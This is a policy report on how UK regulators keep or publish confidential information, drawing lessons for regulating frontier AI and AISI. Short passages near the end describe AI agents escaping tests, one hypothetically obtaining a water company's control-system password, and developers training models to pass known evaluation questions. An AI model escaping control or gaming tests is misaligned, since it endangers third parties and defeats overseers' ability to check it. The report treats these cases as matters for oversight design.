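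The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) announced the terms of the test that March. All seven banks faced the same scenario, in which UK output fell by 5%, unemployment reached 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and the Bank's interest rate rose to 8%. The Bank also said it would publish each bank's results by the end of the year, so the banks knew what would become public before they submitted anything.

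Each bank then projected its losses, income and capital over five years. It also listed the actions its managers would take in such a crisis, such as cutting dividends, bonuses and costs. The Bank of England ran its own analysis, compared the banks with one another and adjusted their projections where it disagreed. It considered each proposed action and accepted only those it thought the bank could carry out.

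The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) gave the results on 2 December. The main measure is a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The third column below shows the lowest ratio each bank would reach if it took no strategic actions, such as cutting lending, and the fourth shows the ratio after the actions the Bank accepted.

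| Bank | Start | Low point before strategic measures | Low point after them | Regulatory minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 13.5% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| HSBC | 14.9% | 10.8% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Lloyds | 14.2% | 10.2% | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| Nationwide | 19.5% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| NatWest | 13.6% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Santander UK | 14.8% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard Chartered | 14.2% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 6.1% |

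Barclays would have had risk-weighted assets of £398 billion at its low point in the stress test. Its capital ratio of 9.3% would therefore have equalled about £37 billion, some £8 billion more than the minimum. The Bank of England concluded that no bank needed to strengthen its position.

The Bank publishes detailed results for each bank, not just whether it passed. Its annex gives each bank's projected losses on loans and trading, and shows that Barclays would have cut its ordinary dividend from £1.2 billion to nothing. On a simpler measure that ignores how risky the assets are, Santander UK would have fallen to 3.5% without strategic measures, close to the 3.25% minimum. But the tables contain the Bank's adjusted figures, so readers can't see how optimistic each bank's original submission was. The tables also leave out individual borrowers' debts.

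Reporting results before and after the banks' own measures would suit AI well. AISI often tests models with the developers' filters switched off, which shows what a model can do but not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. A regulator could publish each model's results with the filters on and off, so that readers could see how far its safety depends on them.

The banks' projections are confidential information under section 348, so the Bank needs a gateway to publish these results without the banks' consent. *The Capital Requirements Regulations 2013* supplied one by adding a paragraph to regulation 9 that lets a regulator disclose confidential information where this is "necessary" for publishing the result of a bank's or investment firm's stress test. Regulation 10D now gives the PRA a matching power for insurers.

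The word "necessary" limits what the Bank can publish, but a firm such as Barclays cannot veto the publication of a bad result. Ministers might have relied on the general gateway in regulation 3, but an express power leaves less room for dispute in court. The provision is very short, and someone drafting an AI bill could copy it almost word for word, replacing the stress test with an evaluation of a frontier model.

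### Where AI differs from banking

Banks cannot refuse supervision. A company needs the PRA's permission to take deposits in Britain, and the PRA can demand information from it and ultimately withdraw that permission. An AI developer can respond to embarrassing published results by refusing AISI's next test, which a bank such as Barclays cannot do with the PRA, so the gateway would be of limited use without a power to obtain the model.

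Testing methods are also much less settled in AI than in banking. All seven banks work from one scenario, and shared accounting and capital rules define what they have to measure. Barclays' 9.3% can be compared with a legal minimum, but there is no such minimum for a model's success rate in a simulated cyberattack. AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra in December 2026 depended partly on a setup error and on the network having no defenders, and another laboratory might reasonably have arranged the test differently. A developer with a poor result would therefore have a stronger case than a bank for disputing the method.

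Standard methods do change. In 2025 the Bank altered the timing and size of some shocks and allowed for lower losses on consumer credit, which makes comparisons with earlier tests less exact. But it explained the changes beforehand and applied them to every bank tested. AI testers could do the same, though they would have to revise their tests much more often. A bank's balance sheet usually changes gradually, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months, long before a two-yearly test would be repeated.

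Publication also carries different risks for banks and AI developers. A very bad stress-test result could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the failure the test was meant to prevent, so the Bank of England announces what each bank must do about its capital at the same time as the result. A very bad result for a model's safeguards could attract people who want to misuse the model. Having a remedy ready before publication helps in both cases. A bank can often raise capital or cut its dividend, but a developer may not know how to fix the model.

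### The reports on RBS and HBOS

Regulators find it much harder to publish an account of a real failure than of a hypothetical one. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) nearly collapsed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion of public money into it. The regulator at the time was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA and PRA replaced in 2013. In December 2010 the FSA announced, in a statement only a few paragraphs long, that it had finished investigating RBS and would take no enforcement action. Politicians and newspapers were furious, and before the end of the month the FSA promised a proper report.

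Section 348 made that promise difficult to keep. The FSA had obtained much of the evidence from RBS for regulatory purposes, so it needed either consent or a gateway to publish it. The Treasury's original version of the gateway for a regulator's own functions did not permit any disclosure that certain EU directives forbade, and one of those directives dealt with banking supervision. The FSA therefore had to seek consent from RBS, the bank it was about to criticise.

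The FSA finally published its report on the failure of RBS in December 2011. The report ran to more than 450 pages and blamed the FSA's own supervision as well as the bank's managers. RBS had little to gain by blocking it, since the bank had new leaders and the government owned most of it. An AI developer still run by its founders, with a new model to sell, might be much less willing to agree to publication.

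The bar also complicated parliamentary scrutiny. The FSA was writing about its own mistakes, so the House of Commons Treasury Committee appointed two advisers, Sir David Walker and Bill Knight, to check whether the report fairly reflected the evidence. This was a sensible compromise, but other MPs and the public had to trust the advisers' judgement about documents they could not read.

A Treasury inquiry would have had easier access. Better Regulation's *Regulation 2 Amendment* (2001) reproduces a gateway, in force since November 2001, that covers the work of Treasury-appointed inquiries into financial services and their reports to the Treasury. A select committee does not qualify because Parliament appoints it.

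The report on HBOS took even longer. HBOS, the owner of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, failed in the same crisis, and Lloyds took it over with government support. The PRA and FCA published their report in November 2015, seven years later. Secrecy contributed to the delay, but the FSA had also waited for enforcement action against a former HBOS executive to end, and the people criticised in the report then had a chance to respond to drafts. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had already published its own highly critical report in April 2013.

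Parliament can sometimes publish information that a regulator is barred from disclosing. The FCA published only a summary of a consultants' report on how RBS's restructuring unit treated struggling small businesses, saying that it needed consent to release the rest. The Treasury Committee demanded the full report and published it in February 2018 under parliamentary privilege, which protects Parliament's publications from legal action. Relying on this routinely for AI incidents would be a poor approach, because politicians would decide case by case which technical details were safe to publish, probably under pressure from the press.

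The Financial Services Act 2012 requires the FCA and PRA to investigate certain serious failures in which their own regulation may have been at fault. They must report to the Treasury, which has to publish the report with some exceptions. An AI bill could include a similar duty. AISI had no such duty when its own tests went wrong in July 2026, and it decided for itself how much to tell the public.

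### The dispute over naming firms under investigation

In February 2024 the FCA proposed to name many more of the firms it investigates. Until then it had announced investigations only in exceptional circumstances, but it now wanted to announce them whenever it judged this to be in the public interest, generally giving the firm no more than one business day's notice. It did not propose to consider harm to the firm when deciding.

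The argument was mostly about fairness rather than section 348. The decision to open an investigation is the FCA's own, not information it receives from the firm, so the FCA can announce it if it leaves out confidential details.

The FCA argued that publicity would deter other firms from similar misconduct and encourage witnesses and whistleblowers to come forward. It said customers would learn of a possible problem earlier, and the public could see whether the FCA was acting on complaints. It also pointed out that other British regulators, including the CMA, already name companies under investigation. These are reasonable arguments. An investigation can last for years, and customers who learn of it only at the end may have kept buying the product until then.

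The industry replied that an announcement could wreck a firm's reputation before anyone had proved wrongdoing. Critics cited figures showing that about two-thirds of FCA investigations ended without action. At that rate, if the FCA had named 30 firms, about 20 would have suffered the publicity without any penalty. The FCA could choose its cases carefully and announce when it closed one, but customers who leave after the first announcement may never see the second. A firm generally cannot recover damages from the FCA unless the FCA acted in bad faith.

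The opposition was unusually broad. Trade associations protested jointly, and the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, publicly urged the FCA to reconsider. Critics feared that London would become a less attractive place to do business. As a compromise, the FCA offered in November 2024 to consider the effect on the firm and give it ten business days to object. This did not satisfy the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, which published a report, *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*, in February 2025.

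The FCA abandoned the public interest test on 12 March 2025, saying there was no consensus for it. The policy it adopted in June keeps the exceptional circumstances test for most investigations into regulated firms. But the FCA can now confirm an investigation that the firm or someone else has already made public. It can also name firms suspected of operating without authorisation, where this would protect consumers or help the investigation, and publish more about the kinds of misconduct it is investigating without naming the firms.

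The objections are much weaker against publishing completed tests. The FCA had wanted to publish suspicions, whereas the Bank publishes results it has checked, using a method the banks knew in advance. An AI regulator could reasonably publish named test results while usually keeping new investigations confidential. It would sometimes need to disclose an investigation to protect users in immediate danger, such as a hospital relying on a model whose safeguards have just failed.

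An AI regulator would find it harder than the FCA to keep firms anonymous in its reports. The FCA can describe poor treatment of customers by "a mortgage lender" without revealing which one, because there are many lenders. If an AI regulator reported that a frontier developer's agents had escaped from a test and attacked a platform for sharing models, most people in the industry would quickly know which company was involved.

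## Ofcom: making companies publish for themselves

The FCA's critics objected to a regulator announcing things about companies. Another approach is to make companies publish the facts themselves. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and, since 2023, the safety of online platforms. It faces a bar on disclosure much like the CMA's, but it will require the largest platforms to publish an annual report on their own safety. Ofcom doesn't need a gateway or consent for this, because the company makes the disclosure.

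Ofcom already has some dealings with AI companies. Early in 2026 it began investigating X because Grok, the AI chatbot on X, had generated images of people undressed, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*.

### The bar in section 393

Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 restricts the disclosure of information about a particular business that Ofcom obtained by using a power in one of several listed Acts. Parliament added the Online Safety Act 2023 to that list, with effect from 26 October 2023, instead of writing a separate secrecy rule for online safety. If Parliament gave Ofcom powers over frontier models, it could apply the same restriction to developers' information by adding the relevant Act to the list.

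The bar lasts as long as someone carries on the business. Only the person running that business has to consent to disclosure, whereas the CMA and the financial regulators may also need consent from whoever supplied the information. If Ofcom made an app store tell it how many British children had downloaded a chatbot, the chatbot's developer could consent to publication, though the app store might argue that the figure concerned its business too. Anyone who discloses protected information in breach of the section commits an offence and can be imprisoned for up to two years.

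The gateways permit disclosure for Ofcom's own functions, criminal investigations, certain civil proceedings and meeting the UK's international obligations. Ofcom can also disclose information to help ministers, the CMA, trading standards departments and some others carry out functions under listed laws. The Online Safety Act added coroners to the recipients, so Ofcom can tell a coroner what a platform showed a child who later died.

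Part 9 of the Enterprise Act also protects volunteered information, but section 393 covers only information obtained "in exercise of a power", and it is debatable whether a voluntary meeting counts. In February 2026 Ofcom defended before a London tribunal its refusal to release details of its meetings and exchanges with Meta, Google, X and TikTok. Campaigners argued that it was stretching the Communications Act to avoid scrutiny (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK online safety regulator defends move to keep engagement with Big Tech*). Ofcom can point out that the Act lets it do anything incidental to its functions, which would make even a meeting an exercise of a power. But on that reading, the phrase would hardly limit the ban on disclosure. An AI regulator would have many such meetings, so a drafter should state expressly whether the ban covers them.

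The section also has no general exception for facts that are already public. It exempts only those that came out in court or that Ofcom lawfully published in certain ways. Nobody is likely to prosecute an official for repeating a company's press release, but the financial regulators' Act handles public information properly, and an AI bill could copy its approach.

### From a notice to a published report

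Ofcom keeps a public register of "categorised" services, which are mostly the larger social media, search and pornography sites. Every year it must send each service's provider a transparency notice setting out what to publish, in what format and by when. Schedule 8 to the Online Safety Act lists the subjects Ofcom can choose from. SCL's *Ofcom publishes draft industry guidance on transparency reporting and information gathering* gives three examples: how common illegal content is on the service, how many users have come across it, and how well the features that protect children work.

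Notices will vary between platforms with factors such as the type of service, its size and the proportion of its users who are children. The final guidance requires each report to cover both core and thematic information, according to MLex's *Online platforms receive final guidance on UK transparency reports* (2025). The core questions should stay much the same from year to year so readers can follow trends, while the thematic questions look more closely at a chosen subject.

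The platform must then publish a complete and materially accurate report. The Act gives it no general right to black out an answer because it is commercially sensitive, so it has to object earlier, when Ofcom sends the draft notice. For example, a platform might agree to publish how often its filter misses terrorist videos, but it would have good reason to resist publishing the exact score at which the filter removes a video, because people could adjust their uploads to stay just below it.

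Ofcom must also produce its own report, drawing conclusions from what the platforms published. Section 393 does not limit what goes into this report, but the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to have regard to the need to leave out, so far as practicable, matters that might seriously harm a company's interests. The CMA does a similar weighing before it redacts a decision.

Risk assessments work similarly. Platforms must assess the risks of illegal content and, where relevant, of content harmful to children. Ofcom receives the full record, and the largest social media and search services (Categories 1 and 2A) also publish a summary.

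| Document | Author | Reader | What it can leave out | First due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment record | Platform | Ofcom | Nothing the Act requires | October 2026 for Categories 1 and 2A |
| Summary of the risk assessment | Platform | Public | Supporting detail | November 2026 |
| Transparency report | Platform | Public | Anything the notice does not request | 2027 |
| Ofcom's transparency report | Ofcom | Public | Matters that might seriously harm a company | 2028 |

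### Slow progress on transparency reports

By early December 2026 no platform had published a transparency report under the Act. Ofcom had expected to start issuing notices in 2025 (*Nowhere to hide for tech firms on online safety*, 2024). It published its final guidance in July 2025 but could not issue notices without a register. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was challenging the government's rules on which services belonged in the top category. The High Court dismissed that claim in August 2025 (SCL, *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's claim judicial review case*, 2025).

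Ofcom then revised its plans. In April 2026, its *Transparency* (2026) gave the public 15 days to suggest what platforms should have to publish. Ofcom published the register on 10 July, and on 26 November it announced a consultation on the notices. The platforms' first reports are due in 2027. *Update on online safety implementation plans* (Ofcom, 2025) puts Ofcom's own summaries a year later, more than four years after the Act became law. An AI regulator on the same timetable would publish its first summary long after the models that prompted the law had become obsolete. Parliament could avoid much of this delay by naming the first companies in the AI law, or by including a simple test for identifying them.

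The risk assessments have moved faster. Ofcom requested and received 104 records in 2025 and published a report on its findings (Ofcom, 2023, timetable last updated July 2026). *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (Littlewood and Miah, 2026) describes the extra duties that now apply to services on the register.

Ofcom also collects information that it has no immediate plan to make companies publish. In October 2026 it announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how the platform handles suspected hate and terror content flagged by users (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom did not publish the report itself with the announcement.

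### The High Court case on Ofcom's demands

In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X information notices demanding detailed figures on content moderation. It asked how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026). Answers to such notices go to Ofcom in confidence.

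Meta, TikTok and X took Ofcom to court over its data demands. X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said that answering it would cost millions of pounds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). On 30 October the High Court ruled against all three because they had failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Meta said it was disappointed and still considered collection on this scale unnecessary.

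The dispute was mainly about the amount of work, and a strict bar on disclosure did not prevent it. Promising confidentiality may therefore do less to win companies' cooperation than officials hope. But the companies sued Ofcom rather than withdraw from Britain, which is some evidence against the fear that American technology companies will leave if Parliament compels them to provide information. It is weaker evidence about unreleased AI models, because a social media company that leaves loses its British users at once, while a developer can stop giving AISI early access and still sell its models here.

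### Sharing with other countries and researchers

Section 393 by itself gives Ofcom little scope to send information abroad, except for criminal matters or under an international obligation. Section 114 of the Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom share information with a foreign regulator to help with that regulator's online safety work, but only if ministers have listed the regulator. The recipient generally needs Ofcom's consent or a court order to pass the information on or use it for another purpose.

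In 2024 ministers listed the European Commission and regulators in Australia, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, but no American agency. A similar gateway for AI would need wording that covered testing bodies such as CAISI as well as regulators.

British law gives researchers outside government no right to see platforms' internal data. They rely on what platforms choose to share, and a platform can withdraw access after an unflattering study. Ofcom could show protected data to academics it had hired to help with its own work, but section 393 has no gateway for studies that academics design themselves.

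In July 2025 an Ofcom report set out three options for improving researchers' access to platforms' information: clarifying the existing law, creating new duties enforced by a regulator, or having an independent intermediary manage access. Parliament had by then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety. Such regulations could let data go directly from the company to the researcher, avoiding the bar on disclosure by Ofcom.

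But ministers do not have to use this power. A year later, Ofcom reported only that the government could create a framework "if it chooses to do so" and that Ofcom was ready to help. Deloitte's *Online Safety Act transparency* contrasts the British system with the EU's, under which large platforms already face independent audits and requests from researchers.

Access would be harder to arrange for frontier AI. Records of how people use a chatbot can be as private as medical notes, and a researcher studying safeguards would want access to the model as well as the data. A regulator could accredit researchers, let them work on the developer's systems and check their findings for dangerous detail before publication. The developer should not do that check, because it could suppress a result by calling it dangerous.

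### What this would mean for a frontier developer

Under a similar law, an AI regulator might send Anthropic a notice requiring it to publish three figures for each model it sells in Britain: how often a specified attack defeats the safeguards, how many serious incidents occurred, and the median time to fix a reported flaw. The regulator would separately demand the test records and incident files, which would stay confidential.

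Suppose the company publishes a median repair time of 12 days, but the confidential files show that it started counting when its engineers confirmed each flaw. The median is 40 days if counted from the day an outsider reported the flaw. The regulator can require the company to publish the corrected figure without revealing the flaws or the attack methods.

Such published safety reports would go further than developers' existing safety frameworks, which mostly describe what a company intends to do. They would also reduce the regulator's legal risk, since a developer would have little basis to sue over figures it had published itself. But the regulator would need staff who could understand the reports, and powers to check that they were complete. Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for the most serious breaches. According to Linklaters, Ofcom said in May 2026 that it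 was exploring two further powers, one to commission reports from outside experts and one to monitor platforms' moderation systems and algorithms remotely in real time.

Developers replace their models too quickly for a yearly report to stay current, so the notice could require publication when each model goes on sale, followed by updates on incidents. The bar would block Freedom of Information requests for nearly everything else, so what the public learned would depend heavily on how well Ofcom wrote its notices.

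### Flattering measures

A company that has to publish figures about itself will want to use the ones that make it look good. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts that break its rules. It removes 500, and its software found 490 of those before any user reported them. The platform can truthfully say that its software found 98% of the posts it removed before any user reported them, although the other 500 are still up.

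AI developers have similar opportunities. A developer might report that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. But the risk from a patient attacker depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is about 87% over 100 attempts if each has an independent 2% chance of success.

A notice can deal with much of this by defining the measure. Ofcom can ask how many users saw harmful content instead of how much content the platform removed. An AI regulator could specify the attack, the number of attempts and the version of the model. The regulator could also require the same core figures from every developer, then compare them with the confidential records.

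Choosing the measures still involves judgement. Check My Ads (2026), a group that campaigns on online advertising, urged Ofcom to make platforms disclose the business incentives that promote illegal harms. Counts of removed posts would not reveal these incentives. An AI regulator might likewise ask how often a developer has postponed a release because of a failed safety test.

Even well-defined figures can mislead readers who compare companies. A platform that looks harder for illegal content will find more of it, and a developer that hires better testers will find more flaws. Ofcom's final guidance includes safeguards against misreading comparisons. For AI, the regulator could have the same outside team test every model for the same number of hours. It would also have to replace some tests regularly and keep the new ones secret until it had used them, because a developer that knows the exact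 questions can train its model to pass them.

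## Health safety investigators: protected evidence and public reports

Ofcom can make a company hand over figures, but figures seldom show why something went wrong. The people who know may be afraid to speak in case they lose their jobs or are sued. For healthcare in England, Parliament created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which publishes its conclusions but keeps its evidence secret, even from the police and other regulators. It has operated since 1 October 2023 under Part 4 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*. The government modelled its predecessor, founded in 2017, on accident investigators in other industries, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026).

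### What HSSIB must keep secret

Section 122 forbids HSSIB and its staff to disclose "protected material" to anyone. Material is protected if it meets three conditions:

1. HSSIB, or someone connected with it, holds the material for the purposes of its investigations.
2. It relates to an incident during healthcare in England that has, or may have, implications for patients' safety.
3. Nobody has already lawfully made it public.

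The ban on disclosure applies even if the incident harmed no one and HSSIB did not investigate it. A report of a near miss that HSSIB reads and files therefore has the same protection as an interview about a death. But the ban covers only what HSSIB holds. If a hospital gives HSSIB a copy of a patient's notes, the patient can still ask the hospital for the originals. The ban matters most for evidence that exists only because of the investigation, such as a nurse's account of a bad night shift.

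Schedule 14 to the *Health and Care Act 2022* contains the main exceptions. HSSIB can disclose material when its own investigation requires it, or to help investigate or prosecute people who obstruct it, lie to it or leak its material. It can also warn someone who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but it can disclose only what that person needs to act. If a nurse tells HSSIB that a drug pump delivers ten times the set dose, HSSIB can alert the manufacturer without naming the nurse.

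Anyone else generally needs a High Court order to obtain HSSIB's protected material. The judge must find that the interests of justice outweigh both the risk of deterring future witnesses and any harm to the improvement of care. Even police investigating a suspected manslaughter need an order, whereas the CMA can give the police information without one. Section 125 stops other bodies from using most of their statutory powers to demand HSSIB's material. Ministers can add exceptions by regulations under section 123, but not for a particular incident.

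Section 124 makes it an offence to disclose protected material knowingly or recklessly if the person knows or suspects that the disclosure is prohibited. The offence also covers former staff, and outsiders who receive material from HSSIB and pass it on without a reasonable excuse. The penalty is a fine, whereas someone who leaks a CMA file can be imprisoned for up to two years.

HSSIB's investigators can enter premises under section 118 and demand answers and documents under section 119. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but people can withhold anything that might incriminate them.

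### Reports without blame

HSSIB must publish a report on every investigation it completes. Under section 113, the report must contain findings of fact, an analysis and any recommendations that HSSIB considers appropriate. The report may not assess blame or legal liability, or whether a professional regulator should act against someone. It also may not name people who were involved in the incident or gave evidence, unless they consent. This protection does not cover organisations, so HSSIB can name a hospital.

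HSSIB can include protected material in a report if it decides that the benefit to patient safety outweighs the risk of deterring witnesses and any harm to the improvement of care. This test does not include a company's commercial interests, although the CMA must consider them before it publishes. But under section 115, anyone the report could adversely affect receives a draft and can comment on it. If HSSIB does not take a comment into account, it must explain why. Anyone to whom the final report addresses recommendations must say in writing what they propose to do.

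Section 117 makes these reports inadmissible in civil, criminal, employment and professional disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court decides otherwise. A doctor can therefore describe a mistake to HSSIB with little fear that the description will be used in a negligence claim.

### Does protection make people more candid?

The argument for this secrecy is that people describe their mistakes more fully when nobody can use their words against them. The power to compel answers is a poor substitute, because a frightened witness can answer every question truthfully and still leave out the most useful fact.

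There is good evidence that the fear is real. Aljabari and Kadhim (2021), in *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, reviewed 30 studies and found that fear of the consequences was the most commonly reported barrier, at 63%. A larger review from 2017, *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, counted 748 mentions of barriers in 110 articles. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 of those mentions, more than any other category. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* summarises a survey of 251 critical care nurses in Iran, in which 49% had experienced an error and 71% had not reported it.

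But legal protection addresses only part of that fear. In the 2017 review, 30 of the 748 mentions, or 4%, specifically concerned litigation. Others concerned being judged by colleagues or damaging working relationships, which banning the investigator from disclosing information may do little to change. The second most common category, with 110 mentions, was the reporting system, so a simpler form might sometimes produce more reports than a new criminal offence would.

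There is less evidence that protection works. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told MPs in June 2026 that there was "no doubt" it improved safety, citing a century of air accident investigation (TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*). Benneyworth knows the work well but was defending HSSIB's own powers. In *Investigating the investigations*, Brunton and Lawn (2026) interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public healthcare, where similar laws protect investigations, and found that the protection helped staff to be open but limited the sharing of lessons.

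*Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a law article written while the Act was still a bill, argues that the safety benefit rests on untested assumptions. Staff might speak more freely without hospitals becoming safer, since somebody still has to act on what they say. None of these studies compares similar hospitals with and without protection, so the size of the benefit is largely a guess. By the end of September 2027, ministers must publish a review of how effectively HSSIB investigates, which may reduce this uncertainty.

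### The film of the Shoreham air crash

Air accident investigators' records have been protected for much longer. An annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside accident investigation. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) needs a court order to release such records for other purposes. In England and Wales, only the High Court can make one. The court must be satisfied that the benefits of release outweigh the harm, in Britain and abroad, to the current investigation or future ones.

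On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police wanted what Hill had told the AAIB, film from cameras in the cockpit, and the results of later tests. Singh (2016), in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport*, the leading judgment, treated the three kinds of evidence differently:

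- **Hill's statements:** The court refused to release them. It thought disclosure would deter future witnesses, and that it would be unfair because the AAIB could compel answers and did not clearly caution witnesses as the police do. The police could interview Hill themselves.
- **The film:** The court ordered its release. Hill had filmed the flight for private and possibly commercial reasons, so the judge doubted that disclosure would stop other pilots from doing the same. The film also recorded the flight as it happened, which no later interview could do.
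- **The tests:** The court refused to release reports on test flights and the aircraft's mechanical condition, for reasons it set out in a confidential annex.

This seems a sensible way to divide the evidence, because the candour argument depends on whether disclosure would change what the next person says or records, and that differs between interviews and camera footage.

The jury at Hill's manslaughter trial watched the film and acquitted him in 2019, but the judge refused to give copies to the BBC and the Press Association. The Senior Coroner for West Sussex, who was holding inquests into the deaths, then asked for the film and for expert reports and transcripts from the trial. A friend of Hill's, a children's cancer doctor, had suggested that reduced blood flow to the brain might have impaired Hill. Hill and three bereaved families supported the coroner's request.

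In *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022), the High Court refused disclosure. The judges saw no credible evidence that the AAIB's investigation was incomplete, flawed or deficient, and therefore no public benefit in letting a coroner investigate the same matters again. They also accepted evidence from an AAIB inspector, Julian Firth, who knew of flight crews that had changed how they handled recordings because of disclosures elsewhere. Several experts whose role had been revealed at an inquest had also told Firth that they would not help the AAIB again.

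The High Court also thought that releasing the film could discourage people from fitting cockpit cameras voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 judgment about the same film. Firth's examples are better than assertion alone, but they came from an organisation opposing disclosure and do not show how often witnesses withhold information. In a Canadian case that Singh mentions, a court released a cockpit recording after noting that nobody had produced evidence of a chilling effect.

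The film also shows the limits of conditions on onward disclosure. The 2016 order required the police to return the film after the criminal case. They returned it but kept copies, and the Chief Constable later admitted that this was a serious breach.

AAIB reports, unlike HSSIB's, are admissible in civil claims. The High Court has quoted evidence from an earlier case that most potential claims over air accidents settle on the basis of AAIB reports. Pilots evidently still talk to the AAIB, so keeping final reports out of the civil courts may not be necessary to protect candour.

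### Families, coroners and the ombudsman

Families object that the people with the strongest interest in the truth can't see the evidence. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor whose client had asked for documents under data protection law complained that the Act cast a "cloak of secrecy" over investigations. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* argues that the ban on disclosure is wrong in principle because families deserve to know why harm happened as well as what happened.

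The Act partly addresses this. HSSIB must have a process for involving patients and families as far as is reasonable and practicable, and it may send them a draft report. But they have no right to read the underlying interviews without a High Court order. The Act doesn't change hospitals' own legal duty to tell patients about serious harm, known as the duty of candour, but hospitals don't always meet it. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* reports that in the first year of one scheme for severe birth injuries, only 77% of NHS trusts had told the families, although they had notified the NHS body that handles negligence claims.

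The government first intended to let coroners see protected material, according to the MDU's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*. The MDU, which defends doctors in legal cases, campaigned for stronger protection, and the final Act contains no exemption for coroners. They can still question the doctors and nurses directly, but they need the High Court's permission to see what those people told HSSIB.

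The Shoreham coroner argued that, without seeing the evidence, she could not tell whether the expert investigation had missed something. The judges had good reason to avoid duplicated inquiries, but their ruling makes an expert body's mistakes harder to find.

The health ombudsman, who investigates complaints about NHS care, can normally demand documents much as a court can. Rob Behrens, who held the post when Parliament debated the bill, objected that the ban would obstruct those investigations. The Act does little to address his objection. Section 126 requires HSSIB and the ombudsman to co-operate on practical arrangements when they investigate the same incident, but it gives the ombudsman no access to protected material.

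### Keeping investigators apart from regulators

In May 2026 the government proposed to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects healthcare providers and can prosecute them. The Department of Health and Social Care promised that the protection would continue inside the CQC, and that enforcement staff would not see protected material.

Many people in patient safety doubted that staff would believe this. The CQC itself warned of a conflict of interest between its investigators and its regulatory staff, as Pulse reported. In October the government dropped the plan, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

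An AI regulator that could fine developers would have the same difficulty. An engineer interviewed by its investigators would have to trust that the notes would never reach other staff who were preparing a penalty. AISI cannot fine developers, but it depends on them for access to their models, and its own tests caused an incident in July 2026. A separate investigator would be more credible, even if it borrowed AISI's technical staff.

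### AI incidents and near misses

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said the government would look at how to identify, report and quickly learn from near misses involving AI. It left the details to discussions with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out any measures. The candour argument is strongest for near misses, because outsiders often can't find out about them unless someone involved reports them.

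Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and obtains a password for a water company's control system. An engineer notices and stops it before any harm occurs. The logs record what the agent did, but investigators learn only from interviewing the engineer that the team had switched off an alarm two weeks earlier, with a manager's agreement, because it kept sounding for no reason. Other developers could learn a lot from that fact, but the engineer has good reason to leave it out.

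A law based on HSSIB's could treat the evidence as follows:

| Information | What the investigator could disclose privately | What it would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews | Nothing without a court order, except to deal with a serious and continuing danger | The facts that explain the incident, without names |
| The agent's logs | Extracts for people who need them to stop a continuing danger | A timeline without reusable attack steps |
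| Internal messages | The same as for logs | The decisions that mattered, usually paraphrased |
| A flaw that nobody has fixed | Enough detail for those who can fix it or protect users | The technical details, after a fix |
| Causes and lessons | Early warnings to other developers | A full account, apart from dangerous detail |
| The developer's name | The name, where a recipient needs it to act | The name after actual harm, but not always after a near miss |

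The protection for logs and messages should cover only the investigator's copies, so that a regulator or a court could still demand the originals from the developer. If it covered the originals too, a company could send the investigator its embarrassing documents and then claim that they were secret. The international aviation rules make this distinction for most records, although they protect cockpit recordings whoever holds them. An agent's logs need less protection than a cockpit recording, because the possibility that a court might read them will not make them less frank. However, the developer might decide to keep fewer logs, so the law should also say what the developer must record.

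The investigator should name the developer after an incident that harms someone, as HSSIB can name a hospital. If a company promptly reports a near miss, the investigator could reasonably publish the lessons without naming the company, unless customers are still at risk. Readers may guess the name anyway, because there are few frontier developers.

### When the source is a company

The analogy with healthcare is weaker when the information comes from a company rather than a frightened employee. A nurse may lose their career by admitting a mistake, whereas a developer has lawyers to check its statement first and weighs disclosure against its share price, possible lawsuits and the launch of its next model. Promising secrecy may make a developer slightly more forthcoming, but a duty to report incidents, with a large fine for hiding them, would probably be more effective.

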